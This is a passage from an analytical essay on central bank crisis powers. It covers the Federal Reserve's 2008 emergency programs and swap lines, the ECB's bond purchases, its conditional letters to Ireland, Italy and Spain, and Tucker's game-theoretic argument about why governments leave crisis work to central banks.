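The Treasury had some power to act before the bill. In July, Congress had authorized it to support Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which backed much of the American mortgage market, and in September the government took control of both companies. On 19 September, the Treasury announced a guarantee for savers in money market funds, using the Exchange Stabilization Fund, which Congress had set up in the 1930s to steady the value of the dollar. This use of the fund was at least as inventive as anything the Fed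 did with section 13(3), and the October law prohibited the Treasury from doing it again.

The Treasury could not put capital into a bank or lend to an insurer until 3 October. It then invested $205 billion in 707 financial institutions. The FDIC guaranteed more than $600 billion of new debt issued by banks and their parent companies, under an emergency provision it already had. When Citigroup came close to failure in November, the Treasury, the FDIC and the Fed divided up the risk on about $300 billion of its assets. Citigroup would bear the first $39.5 billion of losses and a tenth of the losses after that. The Treasury and the FDIC would cover most of the next layer, and the Fed would lend only if losses passed $56.2 billion, which they never did.

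Goodfriend calls the process of getting the money from Congress catastrophic. To win votes, Bernanke had to warn that the alternative was a severe contraction, perhaps another Depression. Goodfriend believes that these warnings and the political fight destroyed confidence and caused the collapse in spending at the end of 2008. He notes that American share prices fell by more than 30% in the four weeks to 10 October. But Lehman's bankruptcy, AIG's near-failure and a run on money market funds also happened in those weeks, and any of them could have frightened investors without Bernanke's warnings. Goodfriend's evidence shows that asking Congress during a panic was slow and alarming, but not that it caused the recession's worst months.

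### Lending to whole markets

A money market fund invests savers' cash in short-term debt and aims to keep each share worth $1. In the week of Lehman's bankruptcy, a large fund that held Lehman's debt fell below $1 a share, and investors in other funds rushed to withdraw. To pay them, the funds had to sell commercial paper, the short-term debt that companies use to cover wages and inventory. If every fund sold at once, prices would collapse and companies would be unable to borrow.

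Legal limits on borrowing by the funds made it impractical for the Fed to lend to them directly, so it lent banks the money to buy commercial paper from them. Suppose a bank bought $100 million of paper from a fund. The Boston Fed lent it the full amount at a lower interest rate than the paper paid, and the bank kept the difference. If the company that issued the paper defaulted, the bank could hand over the paper and owe nothing more, so the Fed bore the risk. Fed staff worked out the procedures over a weekend and opened the program on 22 September. Bernanke says the Fed's programs and the Treasury's guarantee helped to end the run.

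In October, the Fed began to buy commercial paper directly from its issuers, through a company it set up for the purpose. The Fed bought only three-month paper with the highest credit rating. Issuers of unsecured paper paid about two percentage points more than the rate investors expected the Fed to set over those months, and issuers of asset-backed paper paid three points more. These rates made the program unattractive once ordinary lenders came back.

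The borrowers were very different from the member banks that Congress had in mind in 1913. The Swiss bank UBS sold the most paper to the program, $74.5 billion, counting each renewal as a new sale. AIG was second with $60.2 billion. General Electric sold $16.1 billion, Ford's finance company $15.9 billion and the German carmaker BMW $6.2 billion. Foreign firms qualified through their American subsidiaries.

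A third program, which did not start until March 2009, lent to investors who bought securities backed by car loans, credit card debt, student loans and small business loans. The Treasury agreed to take up to the first $20 billion of the risk, and the Fed would lend up to $180 billion to cover anything beyond that. The Fed lent investors a total of $71.1 billion, and by April 2011 no borrower had walked away from a loan.

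Bernanke denied that these programs steered credit to favored borrowers, arguing that they supported broad markets on which many kinds of borrowers relied. He had a point about the commercial paper program, which was open to any American issuer with a high enough rating. His denial is less convincing for the consumer loan program, because Fed officials chose which kinds of loans could qualify and began with car loans, credit cards, student loans and small business loans. There were good reasons to put those first, but deciding which loans come first is a political judgment.

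The Fed committed far more money to mortgages than to any of them. On 25 November, it announced that it would buy up to $500 billion of mortgage bonds guaranteed by Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac or the government agency Ginnie Mae, and in March 2009 it raised the limit to $1.25 trillion. It used its ordinary power to trade in the open market, so it did not have to declare an emergency. According to Bernanke, the rate on 30-year mortgages had barely responded to the Fed's earlier interest rate cuts, but by April 2009 it had fallen by 1 to 1.5 percentage points since the announcement. The recession may have caused some of that fall, since it was pushing down other interest rates too.

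### Dollar swap lines

Many foreign banks had bought American assets with borrowed dollars. Unlike American banks, they had few dollar deposits, so when lenders stopped lending, they had to find dollars elsewhere or sell the assets into a falling market. Their central banks could create euros or pounds but not dollars.

A swap line let a foreign central bank obtain dollars from the Fed and lend them on. If a euro was worth $1.25, for example, the European Central Bank could give the New York Fed €8 billion and receive $10 billion, which it then lent to banks in the euro area. On an agreed date, the two central banks reversed the exchange at the same rate, even if the euro's value had changed. The European Central Bank also passed on the interest its banks had paid. If one of those banks failed to repay, the European Central Bank bore the loss. The Fed could lose money only if a foreign central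 bank did not repay the dollars and its currency had also fallen in value.

The Fed opened the first two dollar swap lines in December 2007, with the European Central Bank and the Swiss National Bank. In September 2008, it added lines with the central banks of Japan, Britain, Canada, Australia, Sweden, Norway and Denmark, and in late October with those of New Zealand, Brazil, Mexico, South Korea and Singapore. The amount outstanding peaked at $586 billion on 4 December 2008, more than under any of the Fed's domestic lending programs. The European Central Bank drew about 80% of the dollars. Brazil, Canada, Singapore and New Zealand never used their lines, although having them may still have reassured investors.

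The legal basis for such large sums was thin. Section 14 lets Reserve Banks buy and sell "cable transfers", a term from the telegraph age that the Board reads as foreign exchange. The Fed had relied on the same reading for smaller swaps after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The Federal Open Market Committee, made up of the Board's governors and some of the Reserve Bank presidents, approved each line and did not need the agreement of the US president or Congress.

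Other countries, including Iceland and Indonesia, asked for a swap line and did not get one. The Fed turned Iceland down in the weeks before its banks collapsed, though it gave lines to Iceland's Nordic neighbors Sweden, Norway and Denmark. The Fed looked for economies that were large enough to matter to the United States, had sound policies and were in trouble mainly because of the panic abroad. Smaller countries could apply to the International Monetary Fund, which lends slowly and with conditions.

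Those are sensible tests for a lender, but applying them meant ranking foreign governments. Mexico and South Korea were important American trading partners, and South Korea was also a military ally. A country with a swap line could protect its banks on easy terms and tell investors that it had the Fed's support, while a country without one had to use up its own reserves or accept the Fund's conditions. Diplomats normally make such choices, and governments answer to voters for them, but the Fed made these because it controlled the dollars.

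### Could anyone else have acted?

The swap lines are the best support for the claim that only the Fed could have done what it did in 2008. No other body can create dollars. GAO cites a New York Fed staff paper which found that many foreign central banks entered the crisis with dollar reserves smaller than the amounts they later borrowed. Buying dollars in the market would have made them even scarcer for everyone else.

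The claim is weakest for the mortgage bonds, because the July 2008 law let the Treasury buy the same kind of bonds, and it bought about $225 billion of them. The Fed was not the only choice, but it was the easier one because it could buy more without asking for a larger budget or a higher limit on government debt.

Whether anyone but the Fed could have rescued single firms depends on how far back one looks. Nobody else could have acted over the weekend of Bear Stearns's collapse. But Goodfriend argues that Volcker's speech gave the Fed an opening to ask Congress for money in April 2008, five months before Lehman failed. Congress might have refused, since the House voted against rescue money even during a panic. But in July Congress gave the Treasury broad powers over Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac before either had failed. Paulson and the Fed made no early request, so it is unknown whether Congress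 would have agreed.

By Goodfriend's count, the Fed funded about two-fifths of its lending without creating new reserves. It raised roughly $250 billion by selling Treasury securities, and the Treasury borrowed the other $300 billion from investors and deposited it at the Fed. The Treasury could raise such sums in the middle of the crisis, but it lacked legal permission to lend them to the firms that needed them. Section 13(3) gave the Fed that permission, which mattered more for this part of the lending than the Fed's power to create money.

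By late 2008, the Fed was acting partly because other bodies could not and partly because using its balance sheet was easier than returning to Congress. After Congress authorized $700 billion for the Treasury on 3 October, the Fed handed part of AIG's debt to the Treasury and took only a remote share of the risk on Citigroup. But it also kept starting programs of its own. It announced the commercial paper program four days after the bill passed, and the consumer loan program and the mortgage purchases in November. The Treasury's money was limited and politically difficult to spend. In the consumer loan program, the Fed originally stood ready to provide nine dollars for each one from the Treasury.

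### Repayment and risk

The Fed got its money back. GAO found that the broad lending programs had earned $19.9 billion and that no program closed by mid-2011 had lost money. AIG repaid its credit line in January 2011. The New York Fed recovered its three Maiden Lane loans in full, with interest, in 2012, and the Treasury sold its last AIG shares that December. Together, the Fed and the Treasury received more from AIG than they had put in.

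The loans were repaid in full, but the public could have lost money on them. Within months, the assets of all three Maiden Lane companies were worth less than the companies owed the Fed, so a forced sale then would have caused a loss. The assets recovered as markets improved in late 2009 and 2010, partly because the Fed, the Treasury and the FDIC were supporting those markets with hundreds of billions of dollars. The Fed's mortgage purchases probably raised the value of some of its own collateral.

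The speed of the work also left gaps in the Fed's controls. Reserve Banks awarded 103 contracts worth $659.4 million to outside firms, including eight of the ten largest without competition. The Fed hired Morgan Stanley to advise on the AIG loan less than a month after agreeing to lend to the firm's London securities business, and the firm earned $108 million for the advice. The New York Fed did not start checking the outside manager's valuations of the Maiden Lane assets until the second quarter of 2009, about a year after the Bear Stearns deal. GAO also found that neither the New York Fed nor the Board had tracked how much they stood to lose across all the emergency programs if the economy got worse.

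## What the European Central Bank did in the euro crisis

After Congress voted money for the Treasury in October 2008, the Fed could hand over part of its rescue work. The ECB had no such partner. By 2011, seventeen countries used the euro, each with its own government, parliament and debt. When investors lost trust in several of those governments, only the ECB could supply enough money quickly, and it used that position to tell elected governments what to do.

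### A currency without a treasury

A government that borrows in its own currency can always repay, because its central bank can create the money. Governments in the euro area had given up this option. Italy, for example, borrowed in euros, which the Bank of Italy could not create on its own authority. *Dear Prime Minister* (2018), a commentary in the American socialist magazine *Jacobin*, argues that if Italy had kept its own currency, its central bank would have ended the speculation against its debt by buying government bonds. Such purchases would probably have stopped the panic, but using them too often would have caused inflation.

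When no central bank backs a government, investors' fear of a default can cause one. Suppose a government owes 120% of its country's yearly income, about what Italy owed in 2011. At 3% interest, the debt costs it 3.6% of national income a year. At 7%, the cost rises to 8.4% once the government has replaced all its old bonds. Investors who fear default demand the higher rate, which makes default more likely. A bank run works in much the same way, except that a bank can borrow from a lender of last resort.

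Some governments, however, could not pay. In 2010 Greece owed more than it could repay in full at any likely interest rate, and its lenders accepted this two years later. A central bank that buys such a government's bonds calms a panic but also takes on losses.

The other governments could and did lend to members in trouble. In May 2010, they set up the European Financial Stability Facility (EFSF), a rescue fund that borrowed from investors with its members' guarantees. It could lend about €440 billion, while Italy alone owed roughly €1.9 trillion. At a summit on 21 July 2011, the leaders agreed to let the fund buy government bonds from investors, but every member had to approve the change at home. Two weeks later, Barroso (2011), the president of the European Commission, urged governments and national parliaments to hurry. Slovakia's parliament rejected the change on 11 October and approved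 it two days later, twelve weeks after the summit, once the government had agreed to an early election.

The ECB could act much faster. Its Governing Council, made up of the heads of the national central banks and six ECB executives, could decide by majority vote in a single meeting.

### The first bond purchases

On 10 May 2010, just after governments had agreed to create the rescue fund, the ECB (2010) announced that it would buy government and private bonds under a new Securities Markets Programme (SMP). It explained the purchases as monetary policy, saying that it wanted to repair markets that had stopped working properly. The ECB sets one interest rate for the whole currency area, and that rate is supposed to reach firms and households through banks and bond markets, a process economists call the transmission of monetary policy. But a Spanish bank rarely borrows more cheaply than the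 Spanish government, so when investors sold Spanish government bonds, Spanish firms paid more for credit even if the ECB had not changed its rate.

The ECB bought the bonds from investors because the treaty barred it from buying them directly from governments. It also took back the money it had created, a practice called sterilization. If it bought €1 billion of bonds, banks gained €1 billion in reserves, and the ECB then offered banks interest to lock up the same amount in fixed-term deposits. Because this left banks with no more money to lend than before and the ECB with more risky debt, it was credit policy by Goodfriend's test.

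The announcement also had a political element. The ECB said that in making its decision it had "taken note" of governments' promises to meet their budget targets and of extra commitments by some of them.

The ECB bought the debt of five countries. At the end of 2012, it and the national central banks held bonds with a face value of €218 billion, of which Italy had issued €102.8 billion, Spain €44.3 billion, Greece €33.9 billion, Portugal €22.8 billion and Ireland €14.2 billion (ECB, *Details on securities holdings acquired under the Securities Markets Programme*, 2013). The ECB published this breakdown in February 2013, almost three years after it started buying. Until then, the public could not see how much support each government had received.

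Two senior German policymakers at the ECB objected to the purchases. Axel Weber, head of the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, criticized them in public and left his post in early 2011. Jürgen Stark, a member of the ECB's executive board, announced his resignation that September.

The purchases did not end the panic. *ECB Policies Involving Government Bond Purchases* reports that interest rates on two-year Italian and Spanish bonds peaked at around 7% in the autumn of 2011, after the ECB had begun buying them. Portuguese and Irish rates reached about 20%. Investors did not know how much the ECB would buy or when it would stop, so they could not count on being able to sell to it later.

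The ECB's position as a creditor made this worse. When Greece cut its debt to private bondholders by more than half in March 2012, it exempted the bonds that the ECB held. If a government owes 100 and can pay only 60, creditors who rank equally each recover 60%. If the ECB holds 20 of that debt and is paid first, the others share the remaining 40 and recover 50%. If the ECB holds 40, they recover a third. Private investors could therefore reasonably conclude that each new ECB purchase made their own bonds riskier.

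### Three-year loans to banks

In December 2011, the ECB (2011) announced that it would offer banks two rounds of three-year loans, which they could repay after one year. Central banks normally lend for a week or a few months. New Bagehot's *Market Support Programs*, part of a database of financial rescues, records that 523 banks borrowed €489.2 billion in the first round and 800 banks borrowed €529.5 billion in the second, at the start of March 2012. Banks used much of this money to repay shorter loans from the ECB, so the net increase in ECB lending was about half the combined total.

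Lending to banks against collateral is ordinary central banking, and these loans were easier to defend than the bond purchases. But they also helped governments to borrow. Suppose a Spanish bank borrowed 100 from the ECB at 1% and bought three-year Spanish government bonds that paid 4%. The bank earned 3 a year and could use the bonds as collateral for the loan. The government had borrowed money that came from the ECB, though the ECB had lent only to the bank.

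The arrangement tied banks and governments more closely together. If Spanish bonds fell in price, Spanish banks lost money, and the government might then have to borrow more to rescue them. In June 2012, Spain asked the other euro-area governments for up to €100 billion for its banks.

### Draghi's promise

On 26 July 2012, Mario Draghi, who had become the ECB's president the previous November, spoke to investors in London. Spain's ten-year interest rate had recently reached a record 7.6%. It fell to 7% on the day of the speech, according to BBC News' *ECB will act to save euro, says Mario Draghi* (2012).

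In *Verbatim of the remarks at the Global Investment Conference*, Draghi (2012) began his well-known promise to do "whatever it takes" to preserve the euro with the words "Within our mandate". He then explained why the mandate allowed it. He said that governments were paying extra interest because investors feared that a government might default, that they would be unable to sell its bonds, and, increasingly, that a country would leave the euro and repay them in a new, weaker currency.

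If investors see a 5% chance that Spain will leave the euro within a year, for example, and expect its new currency to be worth 30% less, they will ask for about 1.5 percentage points of extra interest. The Spanish government cannot easily calm them by cutting its budget, because they fear that the euro itself may not survive. Draghi argued that extra interest fell within the ECB's mandate when it had nothing to do with the borrower and kept the ECB's interest rate from influencing borrowing costs across the economy.

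The argument also limits the ECB's power, because interest that reflects a government's own bad finances stays outside the mandate. But nobody can directly observe how much of a 7% rate reflects those finances, so in practice the limit depends on the ECB's own estimate.

### Outright Monetary Transactions

Six weeks later, the ECB turned the promise into a program called Outright Monetary Transactions (OMT). Its terms, set out in the ECB's *Technical features of Outright Monetary Transactions* (2012), corrected several weaknesses of the earlier purchases.

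| | Securities Markets Programme, 2010–12 | Outright Monetary Transactions, from 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Condition for a government | None in the published terms | A rescue program with the euro-area governments' fund |
| Size | At the ECB's discretion | No limit set in advance |
| Bonds | No stated range of maturities | Mainly one to three years |
| The ECB's rank as a creditor | Exempt from Greece's 2012 losses | Equal to private investors |
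| New money | Absorbed again | Absorbed again |
| Holdings by country | First published in 2013 | To be published monthly |
| Bonds bought | €218 billion still held at the end of 2012 | None |

To qualify, a government first had to ask for help from the EFSF or its permanent successor, the European Stability Mechanism (ESM). The other governments would then agree on the policy demands it had to meet, known as conditionality, and involve the International Monetary Fund (IMF) if possible. In some countries, including Germany, parliament had to vote on the program. Only then would the ECB decide whether to buy, with full discretion to refuse. It would stop buying once it had achieved its aim or if the government broke the terms.

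Draghi said that day that the purchases required governments to keep their commitments (*Text of the speech by ECB President Mario Draghi*). One member of the Governing Council voted against the program, presumably the German member, according to Currency Thoughts' *ECB Fleshes Out a New Facility to Buy Sovereign Bonds* (2012). Jens Weidmann, Weber's successor at the Bundesbank, soon made his opposition public. The European Court of Justice later upheld the program.

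Frances Coppola, a British writer on finance, doubts that the ECB would have enforced the conditions. She argues in *One Bank To Rule Them All* (Coppola, 2014) that the ECB had to prevent a breakup of the euro whatever governments did, so its threats were empty. Suppose the ECB had bought €200 billion of Italian bonds and Italy then abandoned its promised reforms. If the ECB had stopped buying, the panic would have returned and the bonds it held would have lost value. It would therefore have had strong reasons to keep buying, and the Italian government would have known this. Kydland and Prescott found the same time inconsistency in promises about inflation.

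### What the promise achieved

The program had a large effect before the ECB bought any bonds. *The financial and macroeconomic effects of the OMT announcements* (Altavilla, Giannone and Lenza, 2016) used high-frequency market data and found that the announcements lowered the rates on two-year Italian and Spanish bonds by about 2 percentage points, while German and French rates did not change. A government selling €50 billion of such bonds would save €1 billion a year. Two of the three economists worked at the ECB, but the panic did not return to Italy and Spain in the following months, which supports their result.

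*ECB Policies Involving Government Bond Purchases* is more useful for judging Draghi's legal argument. It examines the 2010 and 2012 programs together and attributes 37% of the average fall in Italian, Spanish and Portuguese rates to a lower risk of default and 13% to a lower risk of repayment in another currency. It attributes the remaining 50% to a smaller effect of market segmentation, in which investors stay out of some countries' markets and leave too few buyers for their bonds.

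On these figures, the fear that Draghi stressed most explains only a small part of the fall. But segmentation also obstructs the ECB's interest rate policy, so about 63% of the fall fits his argument. It is less clear whether the other 37%, which came from lower default risk, fits too. The ECB may have reduced that risk simply by ending the panic, since a government that pays less interest is less likely to default. It may also have led investors to expect that someone else would cover a weak government's debts.

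No government ever applied for the bond-buying program, and, as Cecchetti and Tucker noted, the ECB bought no bonds under it. Italy and Spain therefore got lower interest rates without signing the rescue program that the ECB required before it would buy their bonds.

### Letters to governments

While its bond purchases and loans supported governments, the ECB was also privately telling some of them how to run their economies.

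#### Ireland

Irish banks had lost enormous sums on property, and by the autumn of 2010 they depended on central bank loans. When a bank runs out of collateral that the ECB will accept, its national central bank can lend against weaker collateral at its own risk, which is called emergency liquidity assistance. The ECB's Governing Council can block or limit these loans by a two-thirds majority if the loans interfere with the ECB's tasks, so the Council can decide whether a country's banks stay open.

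On Friday 19 November 2010, Trichet (2010), Draghi's predecessor as ECB president, wrote to Brian Lenihan, the Irish finance minister. He said the Council would authorize more emergency lending "only if we receive in writing a commitment" on four points. Ireland had to request financial support from the other euro-area governments. It had to promise budget cuts, economic reforms and a restructuring of its banks, in agreement with the European Commission, the IMF and the ECB. It also had to put new capital into the banks, partly from its own cash reserves, and guarantee that the Central Bank of Ireland would get its emergency loans back. Trichet wanted an answer before markets opened the next week. Ireland applied for a rescue on Sunday 21 November.

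BBC News' *ECB publishes secret Irish bailout letters* called this a threat to cut off the banks. The Irish Times' *Tone of Trichet letter made it clear ECB was calling shots* also called it a threat, but said Ireland was already clearly headed for a rescue. The ECB (2014) denied that the letter had pushed Ireland into a rescue.

The ECB had good reason to worry about its money. *Irish letters*, a set of questions and answers the ECB released with the correspondence, puts its support for Irish banks, including the emergency loans, at about €140 billion in November 2010. That was around 85% of Ireland's yearly output and a quarter of all the ECB's lending, for a country with less than 1% of the ECB's capital. Any lender that exposed would want a guarantee and better-capitalized borrowers. The demand for budget cuts and economic reforms went further, but it had some connection to the loans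 because the guarantee was only as sound as the Irish state's finances.

Coppola thinks Ireland should have called the ECB's bluff, because closing the Irish banks would have brought down the European banking system. She may be right about the damage, but Lenihan had a weekend to decide, and if he had guessed wrong, Irish people would have been the first to lose access to their money.

The ECB also opposed making the banks' senior bondholders, who are repaid before other bondholders, share the losses. It says that holders of lower-ranking bonds had already contributed almost €14 billion, and that by late 2011 Ireland could have saved only another €3 billion to €4 billion on Anglo Irish Bank's senior bonds. It feared that such losses would frighten investors away from other banks in Ireland and abroad, just as the government was putting about €24 billion into Irish banks.

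That fear was reasonable, but the saving came to roughly €650 to €870 for each person in Ireland. Irish taxpayers bore the cost, while much of the benefit went to bondholders and to banks in other countries. The Fed had made a similar choice when it spared AIG's trading partners a loss, but the Irish had even less say over the ECB than Americans had over the Fed. They could not read Trichet's letter until November 2014, after the European Ombudsman had asked the ECB to reconsider keeping it secret.

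#### Italy and Spain

In August 2011, the panic reached Italy and Spain, which were too large for the rescue fund to support. Trichet wrote to both governments on 5 August. Draghi, then governor of the Bank of Italy, also signed the letter to Silvio Berlusconi, the Italian prime minister.

The ECB (2011) wanted Italy to balance its budget in 2013, a year earlier than planned, and to reduce its deficit to 1% of national income in 2012. The Italian government had planned a deficit of 2.7%, according to FIRSTonline's *ECB, Trichet*, so the difference was roughly €27 billion. To find the money, the ECB suggested a higher retirement age for women in private-sector jobs, stricter rules for early pensions, and lower pay for public employees "if necessary".

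It also called for "large scale privatizations" of local services, company-level wage bargaining, new rules on hiring and dismissal, performance indicators in schools and courts, and a commitment to abolish or merge layers of local government such as the provinces. It even recommended that the government enact the main measures by decree, which takes effect at once in Italy, and that parliament ratify them by the end of September. The ECB added that a constitutional reform to tighten budget rules would be appropriate.

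The Spanish letter was similar. Coppola summarizes its main requests as looser labor laws, extra budget savings worth 0.5% of national income, tighter control of regional budgets, and more competition.

The Spanish prime minister, José Luis Rodríguez Zapatero, answered the next day. Zapatero (2011) listed budget savings and labor reforms that Spain had passed or was preparing. He wrote that reforms could not calm markets in time, and in turn asked the ECB to buy Spanish debt "on a sufficient scale" until the governments' rescue fund could do so.

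On Sunday 7 August, the ECB (2011) welcomed the measures Italy and Spain had announced and called on all the governments to carry out their July agreement quickly. It then said that "on the basis of the above assessments" it would actively implement its bond purchases, and it began buying Italian and Spanish bonds the next day.

The ECB has always denied that it bought the bonds in exchange for budget cuts, as BBC News' *ECB told Italy to make budget cuts* reported. The letter to Italy contained no offer of help, as the financial news agency MNI (2011) noted, but the ECB's statement of 7 August linked the bond purchases to budget cuts closely enough that neither government could have missed the connection.

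The ECB had little power to hold Italy to its promises once it had started buying Italian bonds. By the end of August, Berlusconi's government had dropped a planned tax on high earners, although parliament passed a large package of savings in September. Italy's borrowing costs rose again, and Berlusconi resigned in November. This helps explain why the ECB later insisted on a formal rescue program, with other governments setting the terms.

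### The troika

The ECB had a more official political role in the troika, a group of officials from the European Commission, the IMF and the ECB. Greece received a first rescue package of €110 billion in 2010, Ireland one of €85 billion later that year, and Portugal one of €78 billion in 2011. The troika negotiated the conditions and then visited regularly to check whether each government was meeting them. The finance ministers and the IMF made the final decisions on releasing the money, none of which was lent by the ECB.

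The ECB had other interests in the outcome. Grahnlaw (2010), a blog on European law, lists the ECB's decisions in May 2010. On 2 May, the ECB published its assessment of the Greek program. The next day, it announced that Greek banks could keep using their government's bonds as collateral despite falling credit ratings. A week later, it began buying bonds. The ECB was therefore helping to set and monitor the conditions for Greece while lending to Greek banks and buying Greek debt.

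The ECB held Greek bonds, which gave it a reason to prefer budget cuts to a reduction in Greece's debts. It also lent to the banks, so it could put severe pressure on a government that the troika had judged uncooperative. This does not prove that ECB officials gave biased advice, but a government normally keeps these roles separate to avoid that suspicion.

### Cyprus and Greece

In March 2013, the other euro-area governments offered Cyprus €10 billion if it raised another €5.8 billion through a tax on bank deposits, including small deposits that the state insured. On 19 March, the Cypriot parliament rejected the tax with no votes in favor. Two days later, the ECB announced that emergency lending to Cypriot banks would end on Monday 25 March unless the country had a rescue program that would make the banks solvent. Early that Monday, the Cypriot president accepted a new deal that protected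 insured deposits, closed the country's second-largest bank and imposed heavy losses on large depositors.

Bagehot's rule forbids lending to insolvent banks, and Cyprus's banks were clearly in deep trouble. But the ECB gave Cyprus four days to replace a plan that its elected parliament had rejected.

Greece was a harder case. In January 2015, Greeks elected a government led by Alexis Tsipras that wanted to renegotiate the conditions of the country's rescue program. On 4 February, the ECB stopped accepting Greek government bonds as collateral for its ordinary loans, since it could no longer assume that Greece would complete the program. Greek banks then had to rely more on emergency loans from Greece's central bank, up to a ceiling that the ECB's Governing Council reviewed frequently. As depositors withdrew their savings, the Council kept raising the ceiling, which reached about €89 billion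 by late June.

At the end of June, Tsipras called a referendum on the creditors' latest terms. On Sunday 28 June, the ECB left the ceiling where it was. With no more cash available, the government closed the banks and limited withdrawals to €60 a day. A week later, 61% of voters rejected the terms. On 13 July, Tsipras accepted harsh new conditions, and three days later the ECB raised the ceiling by €900 million.

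The ECB had no neutral option. Raising the ceiling on emergency lending to Greek banks would have financed withdrawals from banks that might be insolvent. The ECB froze the ceiling instead, which left Greeks to vote with their banks shut, though it could reasonably say that it had neither cut off the banks nor taken sides. The banks' soundness depended on whether the Greek state could pay its debts, and that depended on negotiations in which the ECB was taking part.

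### Monetary policy or political choice?

The ECB's defense is strongest for OMT. A central bank cannot set one interest rate for a currency area if investors are pricing in the end of the currency. The evidence on segmented markets supports the claim that monetary transmission had broken down. Trichet defended the earlier actions on broader grounds at a European Parliament hearing on the troika. He called the situation in August 2011 dramatic and said that the ECB's purchases of Italian and Spanish bonds had prevented a much worse crisis (Bianchi 2014).

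He may well have been right, but preventing a crisis does not settle who should set the conditions for help. Coppola argues that no treaty gave the ECB the right to dictate policy to a sovereign government, and that the euro area's founders deliberately left budgets to the member states. Howard Davies, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, warns in *Are central banks too powerful for their own good?* that an institution with such powers needs a different form of political accountability from one that only sets interest rates.

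The critics' case is strongest for the Italian letter, because whether to keep Italy's provinces or use performance indicators in its courts has very little to do with inflation. A more flexible economy might have made Italy's debt easier to repay in the long run, and so made the ECB's task easier, but that reasoning would bring almost any economic policy within the ECB's mandate. The advice also came from unelected officials, while Italian ministers who followed it could lose an election over it.

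The ECB was also choosing which governments to support. It could hardly avoid this, because buying every country's bonds in equal proportion would have done little to narrow the gap between Italian and German interest rates. But a narrow purpose could justify that choice without justifying the conditions in the letters. The ECB could have announced what kind of market failure it would correct, as it did in 2012, and left demands about pensions and wages to elected governments.

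### Did governments make room for the ECB?

Governments had already done a good deal by the time Draghi spoke in London. He called their June 2012 summit "a real success" because the leaders had agreed that the crisis required more European integration. He described four parts to this integration: fiscal, financial, economic and political union. He also said that the Commission would propose a single banking supervisor in September. The leaders had agreed that, once the supervisor was in place, the ESM could put capital directly into banks. A government would then no longer have to borrow to rescue them.

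None of this gave Spain money that July. The supervisor did not start work until November 2014, and the leaders had not agreed to large-scale joint borrowing, nor had they enlarged the rescue fund. The ESM would be able to lend €500 billion, about a quarter of what Italy owed. Less than four weeks after the summit, Spain's interest rate reached its record high. Reuters' *Mario Draghi sends strong signal that ECB will act* (2012) reported that Madrid and Rome had been seeking action from the ECB for months.

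Governments left the work to the ECB more clearly in 2011 than in 2012. In August 2011, they had agreed that their fund should buy bonds but had not yet given it the power, and Zapatero openly asked the ECB to fill the gap. The ECB then made its own policy demands of Italy and Spain because no other body had agreed terms with them. The division of work was more sensible in 2012, when governments were to set the conditions through the ESM and the ECB was to supply money without a fixed limit. The day after Draghi's speech, German chancellor Angela Merkel and French president François Hollande backed his message by promising to do everything to protect the euro.

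Davies still thinks the ECB's help let governments avoid difficult decisions. Spain's labor reforms and the new banking supervisor count against the strongest version of that claim, but it fits how governments handled funding. Taxpayers in the other countries stood to bear much of any loss on Spanish bonds, yet their leaders welcomed the ECB's promise without asking their parliaments to approve a commitment of that size. They would have needed every member state's consent to enlarge the rescue fund to match, whereas Draghi needed only a majority of the Governing Council.

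## Why the task falls to the body that can act

The leaders who welcomed Draghi's promise without asking their parliaments for money behaved much as Tucker would expect. Tucker's account began with a remark from June 2013, when Raghuram Rajan, who became governor of India's central bank that year, told an audience of central bankers that they were now the only game in town. Mervyn King, the governor of the Bank of England, replied that in that case he was getting out of town, and he retired a few weeks later.

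Tucker notes in *The only game in town* that the complaint dates back at least to the 1980s, when US Treasury Secretary Donald Regan lamented that politicians would not cut the budget deficit and so left the Federal Reserve to bring down long-term interest rates alone. Tucker disputes Rajan's suggestion that central banks offered themselves for the role, writing in *Unelected Power* that governments volunteered them.

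### The politician moves first

Elected officials have wide powers and few legal duties to use them. A parliament can tax, borrow, spend or take over a bank, but no court will punish it for doing none of these things. A central bank has much narrower powers, but the law that grants them also requires it to pursue its goal.

Tucker imagines a minister and a central banker who meet after a severe economic shock. They agree that government spending and easier money together would work best. After the central banker leaves, the minister's advisers list everyone the minister would have to win over, including cabinet colleagues, a majority in parliament, donors, friendly newspapers and party members. When the minister asks what will happen if the government does nothing, the advisers correctly answer that the central bank will do more.

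Economists call this a Stackelberg game, in which one player moves first and can predict how the other will respond. The minister can wait, knowing that the central banker will have to act. But a central bank acting alone often does the job badly. It can buy time and bring spending forward, as Tucker puts it, but it cannot make an economy more productive. By making the crisis feel less urgent, it may even give governments a reason to put off the repairs that only they can make.

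### A worked example

Suppose a crisis will cost a country 100 if nobody acts. If the government acts, the loss falls to 20. If the central bank acts alone, it falls only to 40, because the bank can lend but cannot, for instance, give failing firms new capital.

The politician in charge bears half of the country's loss, through angry voters and lower tax revenue, and opponents and successors bear the rest. A politician who acts loses another 30 in support. The central bank bears the whole loss, since the public will judge it by whether it did its legal task. If it acts alone, it bears another 10 from criticism and legal risk.

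| | Loss to the country | Cost to the politician | Cost to the central bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| The government acts | 20 | 10 + 30 = 40 | 20 |
| The government waits and the central bank acts | 40 | 20 | 40 + 10 = 50 |
| Nobody acts | 100 | 50 | 100 |

If the government waits, the central bank loses 50 by acting and 100 by standing aside, so it acts. The politician knows this, and would lose 40 by acting but only 20 by waiting, so the politician waits. The country then loses 40 when it could have lost 20.

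Now suppose the law takes away a useful tool by barring the central bank from acting. The politician would lose 50 by waiting and still lose 40 by acting, so the politician acts and the country loses only 20, half of what it lost when the central bank could act.

The same ban leaves the country much worse off if the politician loses 45 in support by acting, perhaps because the opposition controls one house of parliament. The politician then loses 55 in total by acting, more than by letting the crisis run, so nobody acts and the country loses 100. Without the ban, the central bank would have stepped in and limited the loss to 40.

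A ban therefore stops a government from waiting deliberately but does great harm when the government is truly paralysed, and legislators who write one years in advance cannot know which case they will face. With these numbers, the ban produces a net gain of 20 if the politician would lose 30 by acting, and a net loss of 60 if the politician would lose 45. The ban is worth having only if the chance of paralysis is below one in four.

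A country can avoid that gamble by making it easier for the government to act. If a fund that parliament had approved in advance cut the politician's loss from acting from 30 to 5, the total loss would be 15 if the government acted and still 20 if it waited. The government would then act even with the central bank standing ready. Partly for this reason, Tucker wants a "Fiscal Constitution" that would settle beforehand what the government does in a deep recession and whether it will provide capital when everything else has failed.

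### What the pull depends on

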